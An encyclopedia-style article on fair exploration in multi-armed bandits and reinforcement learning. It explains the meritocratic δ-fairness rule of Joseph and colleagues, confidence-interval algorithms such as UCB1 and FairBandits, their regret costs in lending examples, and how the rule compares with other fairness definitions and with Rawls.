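# Fair exploration with confidence intervals, from bandits to reinforcement learning

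## Why learning by trial and error can treat people unfairly

Fair exploration is a machine learning topic concerning systems that choose among people while still learning whom it would be best to choose. A bank deciding on loans or a firm deciding whom to hire gains experience only by choosing someone. An algorithm that learns efficiently will therefore sometimes pass over a better candidate to find out more about a worse one. Researchers study whether a learner can avoid doing this at every point, and how much this slows its learning.

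The founding papers came from a group at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Fairness in Learning* (2016), Matthew Joseph, Michael Kearns, Jamie Morgenstern and Aaron Roth studied bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among a fixed number of options. Seth Neel joined them for *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* (2016), which dealt with applicants whose quality is a linear function of their features. They published a more general version, which also covers infinite sets of options, as *Meritocratic Fairness for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2018). *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Shahin Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, extended the idea to decisions that change the situation in which later decisions are made; the 2017 version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Joseph is the first author of the bandit papers and Jabbari of the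 one on reinforcement learning, though later writers often credit all this work to Kearns.

### What a lender gets to see

Suppose a lender receives several loan applications a day and can grant only one. The lender records whether that applicant repays or defaults, but learns nothing about the others, because nobody can observe whether a person would have repaid a loan they never received. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are observed only after a favourable decision. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) finds the same pattern in school admissions, hiring and criminal justice, and in medicine, where a hospital learns the final diagnosis only for the patients it has tested.

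Outcomes can be missing for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the public records of the American online lender LendingClub for 2012. They contain 390,644 applications and 53,367 issued loans with a known outcome, of which 8,644, or 16 percent, ended in default. For the remaining 337,277 applicants, 86 percent of the total, no repayment record exists. The application data also differ between the two groups, because the credit department may have reduced the amount listed for an issued loan, while a rejected application shows the full amount requested.

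A lender who studies only past borrowers can therefore go wrong without noticing. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a fairness measure can be equal for two groups among accepted applicants and still differ among all applicants. For example, equality of opportunity, a common fairness measure, compares the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender accepts in each group. Among people the lender has already accepted, that share is 100 percent in every group, so the measured gap is always zero, however many creditworthy members of one group the lender turned away.

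Collecting more records of the same kind does not fix this, because each new scoring rule is based on clients whom an earlier rule approved. The lender learns something new only by lending to someone it is unsure about. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes the resulting dilemma in credit, where the lender can either use today's clients to improve its risk estimates or treat them according to the estimates it already has.

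### Arms, merit and regret

The standard model of this dilemma is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payoffs. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the basic protocol. The algorithm has K arms and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and observes that arm's reward, which is between 0 and 1, but observes nothing about the other arms.

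An *arm* is any option the learner can choose in a round, and it may stand for a person, a group or an action. The *reward* is what the learner gets from that choice, for instance 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. The *merit* of an arm is its true expected reward. If borrowers in some category repay 60 percent of their loans in the long run, the merit of that category is 0.60. The lender never sees this number and can only estimate it by averaging the rewards so far. Merit here is relative to the chooser's purpose, so it measures an applicant's value to the lender as a borrower, not what the applicant needs or deserves.

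In the simplest version, merits stay fixed. Joseph and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who has sorted applicants into k categories and cannot tell the members of a category apart. Usually, though, the lender knows more. The *context* of an arm is the set of features that describe it in a given round, such as the current applicant's income and credit history. Merit is then an unknown function of the context, and the function may differ from group to group. In an example from the linear-model paper by Joseph and colleagues, a college degree might predict repayment well in the population at large but poorly in a group whose members mostly grew up with little money, for whom employment history could be a better predictor. A lender who used a single formula for everyone would then turn down creditworthy members of that group because they had not gone to college.

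*Regret* measures what the learning costs the lender. It is the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best available arm. If μ* is the merit of the best arm and μ(aₜ) the merit of the arm chosen in round t, then after T rounds

regret = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

If two categories have merits 0.60 and 0.55, and the lender serves the weaker one 100 times, the regret is 100 × 0.05, or five expected repayments. With contexts, regret compares each choice with the best applicant in that round. A good algorithm keeps total regret growing more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. When a better applicant is refused a loan, regret counts only what the lender loses, not what the applicant loses.

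To keep regret low, a learner must combine *exploitation*, choosing the arm that looks best on the data so far, with *exploration*, choosing an arm in order to learn more about it. Exploitation alone can fail badly. Suppose the first borrower from one category defaults and the first from another repays. A lender who always chooses the category with the higher repayment rate so far will never lend to the first category again, even if nine in ten of its members would repay, because its observed rate stays at zero without new loans.

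### How a confidence interval narrows

An average of 0.55 means little unless we know how many loans it is based on. A *confidence interval* takes that number into account. It is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true merit with a stated probability.

The range narrows as observations accumulate, because lucky and unlucky outcomes partly cancel. With a merit of 0.60, a hundred loans bring 60 repayments on average, and the typical deviation (the standard deviation) is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 5 repayments, which is 5 percentage points. With ten thousand loans, the typical deviation rises to about 49 repayments, but this is only half a percentage point. A hundred times the data therefore makes the estimate ten times as precise. In general, the deviation of the total grows like √n, so the deviation of the average, which is the total divided by n, shrinks like 1/√n.

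Bandit algorithms usually rely on a guarantee that holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. In the form used by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, it implies that the average of n rewards exceeds the true merit by w or more with probability at most e^(−2nw²). The same limit applies to errors in the other direction. Setting this probability equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for w gives

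w = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For a risk of 5 percent on one side, w is 0.27 after 20 loans, 0.14 after 80 and 0.04 after 1,000. Four times the data halves the margin. The margin depends on the risk δ only through a logarithm, so making δ a hundred times smaller widens the margin by only about 60 percent. This helps a learner that needs many intervals to be correct at once, one for each arm in every round. The bound assumes that an arm's expected reward stays the same from one draw to the next, whatever the earlier outcomes were.

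### The upper confidence bound algorithm

An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm picks the arm whose confidence interval reaches highest. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, traces the idea to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985 and by Lai in 1987. The best-known simple version is UCB1, by Auer and colleagues. It first tries every arm once. After that, it computes for each arm

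average reward so far + √( 2 ln t / n ),

where t is the number of rounds played and n the number of times the learner has chosen this arm, and it picks the arm with the largest sum. The term under the root is the exploration bonus. An arm can thus come out on top because it has paid well or because the learner has seldom tried it. Each further trial shrinks an arm's bonus, while the slow growth of ln t raises the bonus of arms left waiting, so the learner returns to every arm eventually.

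This optimism is sound because a learner that overrates an arm and picks it gets new rewards that lower the estimate, while one that underrates an arm and leaves it alone gets no data to correct the mistake. Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1 chooses an arm whose merit is Δ below the best on average no more than 8 ln T / Δ² times in T rounds, plus a small constant. Some such growth is unavoidable, since Lai and Robbins had already shown that, under mild conditions, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

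Suppose a lender has one loan to give and two applicants, one from category A and one from category B. Category A has repaid 60 percent of 1,000 loans, and category B has repaid 55 percent of 20 loans. With t = 1,020, UCB1 computes the following.

| | Average | Loans so far | Exploration bonus | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1,000 | √(13.86 / 1,000) = 0.12 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.55 | 20 | √(13.86 / 20) = 0.83 | 1.38 |

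UCB1 picks B. B's upper end of 1.38 is higher than any possible repayment rate, which means that 20 loans are too few for this cautious formula to rule out any high rate for B. Less cautious intervals lead to the same choice. With ordinary 95 percent intervals, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the upper ends are 0.63 for A and 0.77 for B.

If B's average stayed at 0.55, UCB1 would choose B about 480 times in a row, until B had received about 500 loans in total and its upper bound had dropped to A's. The applicant from A would have no chance of being chosen in any of those rounds.

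Whether this wrongs A depends on the true merits. Suppose B's merit is 0.65 and A's is 0.60. Then the applicant from B was the better choice, and the applicant from A has no complaint on grounds of merit. Suppose instead that both estimates are exact. Then 480 people from A have lost a loan to someone less likely to repay. The lender gives up about 24 expected repayments over the same period but gains a reliable estimate of B, which improves its later decisions. The 480 people who lost loans get nothing from that estimate. The lender cannot tell from 20 loans which case it is in, yet UCB1 chooses B with probability 1.

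An algorithm with low regret can still treat people unfairly. With merits of 0.60 and 0.55, the guarantee of Auer and colleagues allows an algorithm to choose the worse category about 44,000 times in a million rounds, or in about 4 percent of decisions. That percentage falls as the rounds go on, but the number of people affected keeps rising. Joseph and colleagues raise this objection in their 2018 paper and use simulations to count the people a UCB algorithm passes over.

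Without the exploration bonus, the unfairness could fall on B instead. A lender who went by averages alone would choose A, 0.60 against 0.55. If B's merit were in fact 0.65, the lender would keep refusing the better applicant and never collect the data that would reveal the mistake. Joseph and colleagues therefore see a danger in both exploration, which favours uncertainty over quality, and exploitation, which can misidentify the best applicant. Uncertainty is also spread unevenly over the population. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) cites evidence that credit score data are missing more often for minority applicants, so an algorithm that responds to uncertainty may respond indirectly to group membership. Researchers disagree on whether a preference for little-known applicants is unjust in that case.

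Two simple policies never give a worse applicant a higher chance of being chosen than a better one. One is a lottery in which every applicant has an equal chance, and the other is always choosing the applicant with the highest merit. The lottery ignores what the lender learns, and choosing by merit requires knowledge the lender doesn't have at the start. To be fair throughout, a learner must move from the lottery to choosing by merit without ever favouring a worse applicant.

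## Stating the rule: no better chance for the less qualified

Joseph and colleagues put this requirement into a definition. Let μᵢ(t) be the merit of arm i in round t, and pᵢ(t) the probability with which the algorithm chooses that arm, given everything it has observed before. The algorithm is *δ-fair* if, for any merits and any contexts, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ in every round t and for every pair of arms i and j:

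pᵢ(t) > pⱼ(t) only if μᵢ(t) > μⱼ(t).

One applicant may thus have a better chance than another only if the first has higher true merit. Later papers from the group call this rule *weakly meritocratic fairness*.

### Reading the definition

The rule applies to applicants' chances of getting a loan, not to who gets it. When two equally good applicants compete for one loan, one must go without, and this is fair as long as both had the same chance before the draw. Even a worse applicant may win, if their chance was no higher than the better applicant's.

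The rule depends on the applicants' true merits, which the lender does not know. A lender who favours A over B because of misleading data breaks the rule, however careful the calculation was. The rule covers every pair of applicants, so the third-best of ten may not have a lower chance than the fourth-best. It also applies from the first decision onwards.

The rule must hold "for any merits", not only for those that happen to suit the algorithm. A lender who always chose category A would never favour a worse applicant if A happened to be best. To be δ-fair, the same algorithm must also avoid favouring worse applicants when A is worst, and always choosing A fails that requirement.

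The probability 1 − δ applies to whole runs of the algorithm. With δ = 0.05, a run has at least a 95 percent chance of containing no unfair rounds, which is much stricter than allowing 5 percent of rounds to be unfair. If a run does contain an unfair round, though, the definition doesn't limit how many others are unfair. The lender needs δ to be above zero because, as long as nobody's repayment is certain, any record of repayments and defaults could have come from equally good applicants by luck. With δ = 0, the lender would have to give every applicant an equal chance for ever.

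Suppose now that three applicants have merits of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. Here are five ways of dividing the chances among them.

| Chance of A (merit 0.8) | Chance of B (merit 0.8) | Chance of C (merit 0.5) | Expected reward | Does it satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.70 | Yes. No one has a better chance than anyone else. |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.74 | Yes. Only A and B have an advantage, and only over C. |
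| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | Yes. This is also the best the lender can do. |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | No. A has a better chance than B but no higher merit. |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.68 | No. C has a better chance than A and B but lower merit. |

The fourth row fails because the rule allows a better chance only for higher merit, so A and B must have equal chances when their merit is equal. The lender loses nothing by always choosing A, so its regret is zero, and a check on regret alone would miss the unfairness to B.

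Joseph and colleagues also considered a weaker rule that protects only people of equal merit. The last row would satisfy it, because A and B have the same chance and no one else has the same merit as C. They preferred the stronger rule because it does more to ensure fair treatment for individuals.

Writers do not use the word "meritocratic" consistently. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) uses "meritocratic fairness" for the 2016 version, in which the learner knows k groups in advance, and "weakly meritocratic fairness" for the 2018 version, in which the learner does not need to know who belongs to which group. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses the term to mean that chances must be proportional to merit. With merits of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, A and B would each have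 a chance of 0.38 and C a chance of 0.24. These chances also satisfy the rule of Joseph and colleagues, but under the proportional rule the lender can never leave C out, even once it knows all the merits.

### What the rule leaves open

The word "weakly" means the rule is one-sided. It forbids favouring a worse applicant but doesn't require favouring a better one, so a lender who draws lots for every loan obeys it. Treating people alike despite real differences is not always a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airport security, where staff scan everyone's bags although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden.

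But because the rule is one-sided, it also permits what Jabbari and colleagues call "conditional discrimination". Suppose one applicant from group A and one from group B compete for a loan each day, and each group has the better applicant on half of the days. The lender chooses A's applicant whenever that applicant is better, and tosses a coin whenever B's is better. No one has a better chance than a more creditworthy rival, so the lender obeys the rule every day. Yet group A receives 75 percent of the loans, and the two groups are equally good.

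A lender who also wants low regret cannot keep doing this. If the better applicant leads by 0.1 each day, the lender loses an average of 0.05 repayments every second day by tossing a coin. The loss reaches 25 repayments in 1,000 days and keeps growing in proportion to time. Requiring low regret therefore rules out conditional discrimination in the long run, but nothing rules it out early in the learning process.

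The rule also compares people only within a round. In their linear-model paper, Joseph and colleagues point out that a learner could therefore follow the rule and still give the best applicant a loan outright in rounds when that person is from a majority subgroup, but hold a lottery when the best applicant is from a minority. Their algorithm did not do this in a simulation designed to provoke unequal treatment of subgroups, but they say their theory does not explain why.

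Jabbari and colleagues therefore present the rule as necessary for fairness but not sufficient. A stricter rule could require that better applicants always have a higher chance and equally good applicants the same chance. Any algorithm that obeyed this stricter rule would also obey the weak one, so a proof that no algorithm can learn quickly under the weak rule covers both. This makes the impossibility results stronger but the positive results weaker, because an algorithm that obeys the weak rule may break the stricter one. For example, a learner that starts with a lottery breaks the stricter rule in its first round unless all applicants are equally good.

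The impossibility results in the 2016 bandit paper hold even under the weak rule, which protects only equals. However, they do not apply to every idea of fairness. A quota may require the lender to favour an applicant of lower merit, which the weak rule forbids, so a proof about algorithms that obey the weak rule does not show how much the lender would lose by using a quota.

### Other definitions of fairness

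*Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, requires a lender to accept the same share of applicants from each group. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from group X would repay and 40 of 100 from group Y would, and the lender knows exactly who they are and has 100 loans to give. Under parity, it must give 50 loans to each group, so ten creditworthy people from X go without and ten people from Y receive loans on which they will default. The rule of Joseph and colleagues forbids this and allows the lender to give the loans to the 100 applicants who would repay. Joseph and colleagues do not consider it discrimination if fewer people get loans in a population that is less creditworthy on average.

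Parity can also hold while individuals are treated in obviously unfair ways. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that parity allows a lender to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on the second group.

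Hardt and his co-authors proposed *equality of opportunity* instead. If Y = 1 means that a person would repay and Ŷ = 1 that the lender accepts this person, then two groups A and B must satisfy

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | group A, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | group B, Y = 1).

In the example with 60 and 40 creditworthy applicants, a lender who accepts exactly those people meets this condition, since the share accepted is 100 percent in both groups. But the condition concerns only group averages, so a lender could also meet it by accepting half of the creditworthy people in each group and picking them by surname.

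Joseph and colleagues call their rule a stronger constraint because it applies to individuals, but neither rule implies the other. The lender who tosses a coin whenever group B has the better applicant obeys their rule, yet violates equality of opportunity, because people from group A who would repay receive loans more often than people from group B who would repay. Hardt and colleagues correct a predictor after training and assume that the relation between groups, predictions and outcomes is already known, whereas Joseph and colleagues regulate the decisions by which the lender learns it.

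The closest relative of δ-fairness is the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. By itself the principle is vague. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, both sides could invoke it in the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, because it does not settle which similarities matter. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made it precise by assuming a measure d(x, y) of how different two people x and y are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a decision between yes and no, their condition becomes

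|chance of x − chance of y| ≤ d(x, y).

Two people at a distance of 0.1 may then differ in their chance of a loan by at most 10 percentage points. Someone has to supply the distances, and Dwork and colleagues suggest a regulator or a civil rights organisation. They admit that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the hardest parts of their approach.

Joseph and colleagues use merit in place of an outside measure, so they need no regulator, but the learner has to learn merit while obeying a rule that depends on it. The two conditions also restrict different things. If two applicants have merits of 0.80 and 0.79, and distance is the difference in merit, Dwork and colleagues allow their chances of a loan to differ by only one percentage point, whereas δ-fairness allows the better applicant to get the loan for certain. If the merits are 0.9 and 0.1, the distance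 is 0.8, so the condition of Dwork and colleagues on its own would allow the worse applicant a higher chance, by up to 80 percentage points. δ-fairness allows the worse applicant no advantage.

### Is this Rawls's fair equality of opportunity?

In *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning*, Joseph and colleagues presented their rule as a mathematical form of "fair equality of opportunity", a principle of the American philosopher John Rawls. They credit Glen Weyl with pointing out the connection. Rawls held that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of success, regardless of where they start in society. The title of the 2018 version no longer mentions Rawls.

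Both ideas require equal treatment of equals. If an applicant from a poor family and one from a rich family are equally likely to repay, δ-fairness gives them the same chance. The separate formula for each group in the linear model serves the same purpose.

But Rawls meant something more demanding. In the passage that Bruenig (2012) quotes in *Liberal equality of opportunity according to Rawls*, positions must be formally open to all, and everyone must also have a fair chance to attain them. Rawls would want two people with equal talent and ambition to have the same prospects, even if one went to a much worse school. But if that person now earns less because of their schooling and is less likely to repay, the rule allows the lender to turn them down every time. Merit as Joseph and colleagues define it already includes the effects of the starting place that Rawls wanted to neutralise. A single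 lender could hardly neutralise them anyway, since Rawls was concerned with people's prospects in society as a whole.

Their rule is closer to *formal* equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* defines this as considering all applications on their merits and choosing the most qualified applicant. For banks, it means lending according to expected profit, which is almost exactly the merit of an arm. Joseph and colleagues cite a legal precedent that fits this view, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court held that Congress had made job qualifications the controlling factor in hiring.

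δ-fairness does not fully match even formal equality of opportunity, which rules out a lottery unless the applicants are equally qualified or there is no feasible and cost-effective way to tell them apart. The second exception describes the early rounds of fair learning rather well, when the lender draws lots because it lacks data. But δ-fairness permits the lottery even after the lender knows who is better. It is best understood as a weakened form of careers open to talents, and the Rawlsian reading holds only if "talent" means how well someone would perform now.

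### Why a rule that the best policy obeys still slows learning

A fairness rule usually leaves the decision-maker worse off because it forbids something they want to do. This rule allows the lender to choose the best applicant, which is what the lender wants, but Joseph and colleagues show that following it still leaves the lender worse off.

1. If the lender knew every merit, its best policy would be to choose the applicant with the highest merit and to draw lots in case of a tie.
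2. This policy obeys the rule, because no one ever has a better chance than someone of equal or higher merit.
3. The lender does not know the merits, yet it must obey the rule whatever they are. It may therefore favour one applicant over another only when the data make it very unlikely that the other is equally good or better.
4. Until then both must have the same chance, even if the lender would earn more or learn faster by favouring one of them.

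The rule therefore restricts how the learner reaches the best policy, but not the policy itself. In the earlier example, the lender has made 1,000 loans to category A and 20 to category B. The ordinary 95 percent intervals run from 0.57 to 0.63 for A and from 0.33 to 0.77 for B. B may be better or worse than A, so the lender has to choose between them with equal probability.

The coin toss is wasteful because half of the loans still go to A, which the lender already knows well. The UCB1 algorithm could collect 480 further observations of B in 480 rounds, while the coin toss would take about 960. If B is worse, with a merit of 0.55 against 0.60 for A, the lender must keep serving it until the evidence is strong enough to show this, at an expected loss of 0.025 repayments per round. The delay grows steeply with the number of arms. Joseph and colleagues prove that with k arms a fair learner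 may need on the order of k³ rounds before its average loss becomes small, while ordinary algorithms need on the order of k.

### Should every round count?

Much of this loss comes from requiring every round to be fair. Someone might object that a few unfair decisions are acceptable if the system soon treats everyone better, and that no human loan officer is perfect either.

Jabbari and colleagues reply that the people in the early rounds are real applicants. Allowing unfairness during training could mean treating them very badly, especially when learning takes a long time or never ends. Many systems keep updating their models, so looser rules for training might apply indefinitely.

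The linear-model paper gives a sharper argument against requiring only that unfair rounds be rare. Under that rule, an algorithm could always prefer less qualified white male lawyers to more qualified female scientists, as long as the two groups seldom competed. For example, if 1 percent of a million rounds could be unfair, all 10,000 unfair rounds could affect a group that appears in only 1 percent of rounds, and its members would be treated unfairly every time they applied.

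The 2018 paper by Joseph and colleagues simulates 10,000 rounds, each with ten candidates described by two features. A UCB algorithm accepted every candidate whose upper confidence bound was above zero. It rejected nearly 400 candidates in rounds where it accepted someone less qualified, about 0.4 percent of the 100,000 candidates. In a second experiment with two populations, members of one were significantly more likely to be rejected in this way, so a low overall rate does not show that such rejections are spread evenly across groups.

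These replies show why the rule should not allow even a small share of rounds to be unfair, but they do not show that every breach is equally serious. Under δ-fairness, giving an applicant of merit 0.799 a 51 percent chance against a rival of merit 0.800 breaks the rule, as does always choosing an applicant of merit 0.5 over one of merit 0.8. The rule isn't absolute, since with probability up to δ a run may contain any number of unfair rounds, and a bank that deploys the system gets only one run. Jabbari and colleagues see no clear way to exempt even a small fraction of decisions without allowing discrimination against a correspondingly small population. When they relax the rule, they still apply it in every round but tolerate small differences in merit.

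## Comparing intervals for a fixed set of options

The simplest setting for a fair learner is a fixed set of k arms whose merits never change. In the loan officer's case, the arms are the k categories, and one applicant from each competes for a single loan in every round. Joseph and colleagues designed an algorithm for this setting called FairBandits. It starts with a lottery among all the arms and removes arms once the data show that they are worse than the rest. It satisfies δ-fairness but starts slowly as a result, and Joseph and colleagues proved that no fair algorithm can avoid a slow start in every case.

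### The procedure

For each arm, FairBandits records the average reward so far, the number n of times it has chosen the arm, and a confidence interval around the average. Two arms are *linked* if their intervals overlap, and *chained* if a sequence of linked arms joins them. Arms can be chained even if their intervals are far apart, because the intervals of other arms can connect them. The *active set* contains the arms still in the lottery.

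1. At the start, put all k arms in the active set and give each one the interval from 0 to 1.
2. In each round, find the active arm whose interval reaches highest.
3. Keep that arm and all active arms chained to it. Drop the others for good.
4. Choose one of the remaining arms at random, all with the same probability.
5. Observe the reward and update the average and the interval of the chosen arm. Leave the other intervals as they are, and go back to step 2.

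A UCB algorithm would choose the arm from step 2 outright. FairBandits uses it only to decide which arms stay in.

Step 3 can require equal chances for two options whose intervals don't overlap, which looks too cautious at first. Suppose A's interval lies entirely above C's, while B's interval overlaps both. The lender can be confident that A is better than C. But B may be as good as A, so A and B need equal chances, and C may be as good as B, so B and C need equal chances. A and C must then have equal chances too.

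In *Fairness Constraints and Reward Manipulation in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kontalexi (2024) compares FairBandits with successive elimination, a standard bandit algorithm that drops an arm as soon as another active arm's interval lies entirely above it. Successive elimination would remove C immediately. Suppose B and C have the same merit, and C's interval is lower only because several of its first borrowers defaulted by chance. Applicants from B would still have a chance of a loan while applicants from C would have none, which breaks the rule. FairBandits keeps both arms until the data separate them from each other or separate both from A.

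A dropped arm never returns, because merits do not change and good evidence that an arm is worse remains good evidence. Every active arm has therefore taken part in every lottery since the first round, so the learner has tried these arms about equally often.

### How wide the intervals must be

Suppose the learner has just chosen an arm in round t, for the n-th time. The new interval is the arm's average plus or minus

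√( L / (2n) ), where L = ln( (π(t+1))² / (3δ) ).

This is the Chernoff–Hoeffding margin from the introduction, with an acceptable risk that shrinks each round. The interval misses the true merit, in either direction, with probability at most 6δ/(π²(t+1)²).

The risk shrinks from round to round because the guarantee must cover all rounds at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The numbers 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... add up to π²/6, so the risks of all the rounds add up to less than δ, however many rounds there are for the lender.

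Joseph and colleagues add up the probability of error over rounds, without multiplying by the k intervals, because each round can introduce only one new error. A round changes only the chosen arm's interval. The other intervals and the merits stay the same, so any of those intervals that contained its arm's true merit before the round still contains it afterward. The starting intervals, from 0 to 1, cannot be wrong.

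This argument has a small gap. The basic Chernoff–Hoeffding bound applies to a number of observations fixed in advance. This causes no problem while all arms are active, because only the lottery determines how often the learner tries each arm. Once arms drop out, however, the number of observations of the remaining arms depends on earlier repayments and defaults. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the standard remedy, which is to make the bound hold for every possible number of observations at once. Lecture notes from the University of Washington do this for all arms together, using the same sum of π²/6. For FairBandits, replacing δ by δ/k in the formula is enough. An arm's n-th observation cannot come before round n, so its error probabilities add up to at most δ/k, and those of all k arms to at most δ. The intervals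 widen only slightly, since k enters through a logarithm.

With four arms and δ = 0.05, the intervals in FairBandits are wider than the range from 0 to 1 for about the first hundred rounds, so the lender learns nothing from them. *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* (2021) presents a method whose intervals are also valid at every sample size but are narrower than 1 even after a single observation. A lender could use such intervals in FairBandits without losing fairness, because the fairness proof requires only that the intervals contain the true merits.

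### An example with four categories

Suppose categories A, B, C and D have merits of 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.10, and δ = 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every average equals the true merit and that the lottery picks each active arm equally often. The intervals then develop as follows.

| | Round 1,000 (margin 0.19) | Round 1,200 (margin 0.175) | Round 3,365 (margin 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
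| A | 0.61 to 0.99 | 0.625 to 0.975 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| B | 0.41 to 0.79 | 0.425 to 0.775 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| C | 0.26 to 0.64 | 0.275 to 0.625 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| D | −0.09 to 0.29 | −0.075 to 0.275 | dropped |

At round 1,000, the lender has made 250 loans to each category. A's interval starts at 0.61 and D's ends at 0.29, so the lender has excellent evidence that A is better than D. But A's interval overlaps with B's, B's with C's, and C's with D's, so all four are chained and D's applicants still have a one-in-four chance of getting each loan.

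D drops out around round 1,200, when its interval separates from C's. C's interval separates from A's at the same time, since both gaps are 0.35, but B's interval still overlaps both A's and C's, so C stays in the lottery. With only three categories left, each collects data somewhat faster. Around round 3,365, the intervals of A and B separate. B and C still overlap, but neither is chained to A any longer, so both drop out and A gets every loan from then on.

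In a real run, chance would shift these exit times. After 300 loans each, the difference between the averages of C and D would typically be off by about 0.03, enough to shift D's exit by a couple of hundred rounds. The choice of δ has a fairly small effect. With δ = 0.001, a guarantee fifty times as strict, D would leave around round 1,480 and B and C around round 4,080. Using δ/k instead of δ to close the gap in the proof would move the exits in the table to about rounds 1,300 and 3,620.

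With the lottery, the lender loses 0.31 expected repayments per round while all four categories are included and 0.18 per round after D has left, for a total of about 770. Under the same simplifying assumptions, the lender would lose about 340 with successive elimination using the same intervals, and about 95 by round 3,365 with UCB1. UCB1's losses would keep growing slowly after that, but would total only about 250 after a million rounds.

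By round 3,365, UCB1 would also have made fewer loans to the weaker categories, about 335 compared with about 2,340 under FairBandits. Applicants from A lose a loan to a less creditworthy rival about seven times as often under the fair algorithm. But FairBandits gave them the same chance as their rivals each time, while UCB1 gave them no chance in the 335 or so rounds when it chose a rival. Someone who cares only about how many people lose out to a worse candidate would prefer UCB1 here.

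The total loss in this example also depends heavily on the arms in the middle. Without category B, neighboring merits would be 0.35 apart, and the lender could drop both C and D around round 870, after losing about 300 repayments. Adding B keeps C in the lottery for another 2,500 rounds and more than doubles the total loss, even though B is a better category than C or D.

### Why the procedure is fair

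The proof by Joseph and colleagues takes only a few lines. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true merit of its arm in every round. We assume this holds and compare any two arms in any round.

- If both are active, they have the same chance, which the rule always allows.
- If the learner has dropped both, neither has any chance, which is also allowed.
- If i is active and j is not, consider the round in which the learner dropped j. The intervals of the chained arms overlapped and so formed one unbroken stretch up to the highest upper end. The interval of j did not touch this stretch and did not reach above it, so it lay entirely below. The merit of j was inside the lower interval and the merit of i inside a higher one, so i is truly better.

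Because merits are fixed, the comparison with a dropped arm remains correct in all later rounds, so if every interval in a run is correct, every round is fair. If one interval is wrong, the learner may drop a good arm by mistake, and the mistake is permanent because the learner never readmits an arm. A lender would not notice the mistake, since it no longer collects data on that arm.

### What the lottery costs

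Joseph and colleagues prove that the regret of FairBandits after T rounds is at most of the order

√( k³ T ln(Tk/δ) ).

The derivation shows where the factor k³ comes from.

1. Every active arm has had a chance of at least 1/k in each round. After t rounds, the learner has therefore chosen it about t/k times. With high probability, the number falls short of this by no more than √( (t/2) ln(2kt²/δ) ).
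2. Putting n = t/k into the formula for the margin gives an interval of total width √(2kL/t), where L is the logarithm defined above. Call this width η.
3. The best arm stays active as long as the intervals are correct. Its interval contains the highest merit of all, so no other interval can lie entirely above it.
4. Every other active arm is chained to the best one. The chain contains at most k intervals, each no wider than η, so the merit of any active arm is at most kη below the best.
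5. The loss in round t is therefore at most k√(2kL/t). Adding up 1/√t over T rounds gives less than 2√T, so the total loss is at most about 2k√(2kLT), which is of the order √(k³TL).

In the earliest rounds, the possible shortfall in step 1 is too large for the estimate to be useful. These rounds add a term of about k³, which does not change the order of the bound once T exceeds k³. The intervals also fail in some runs, with a probability of the order of δ. The lender could lose up to one repayment per round in these runs, which adds a loss of the order of δT in expectation. The theorem therefore requires δ to be below 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million rounds. With a larger δ, the algorithm is still δ-fair, but this bound on the regret no longer applies.

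In step 4, fairness can greatly increase the loss per round. A UCB algorithm loses at most the width of one interval per round, as *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) observes. It picks the arm whose interval reaches highest, and if the intervals are correct, the upper end of this interval is at or above the best merit. The chosen arm's merit lies in the same interval, so it is at most one interval width below the best. In FairBandits, the chosen arm may be at the far end of a chain, up to k widths away.

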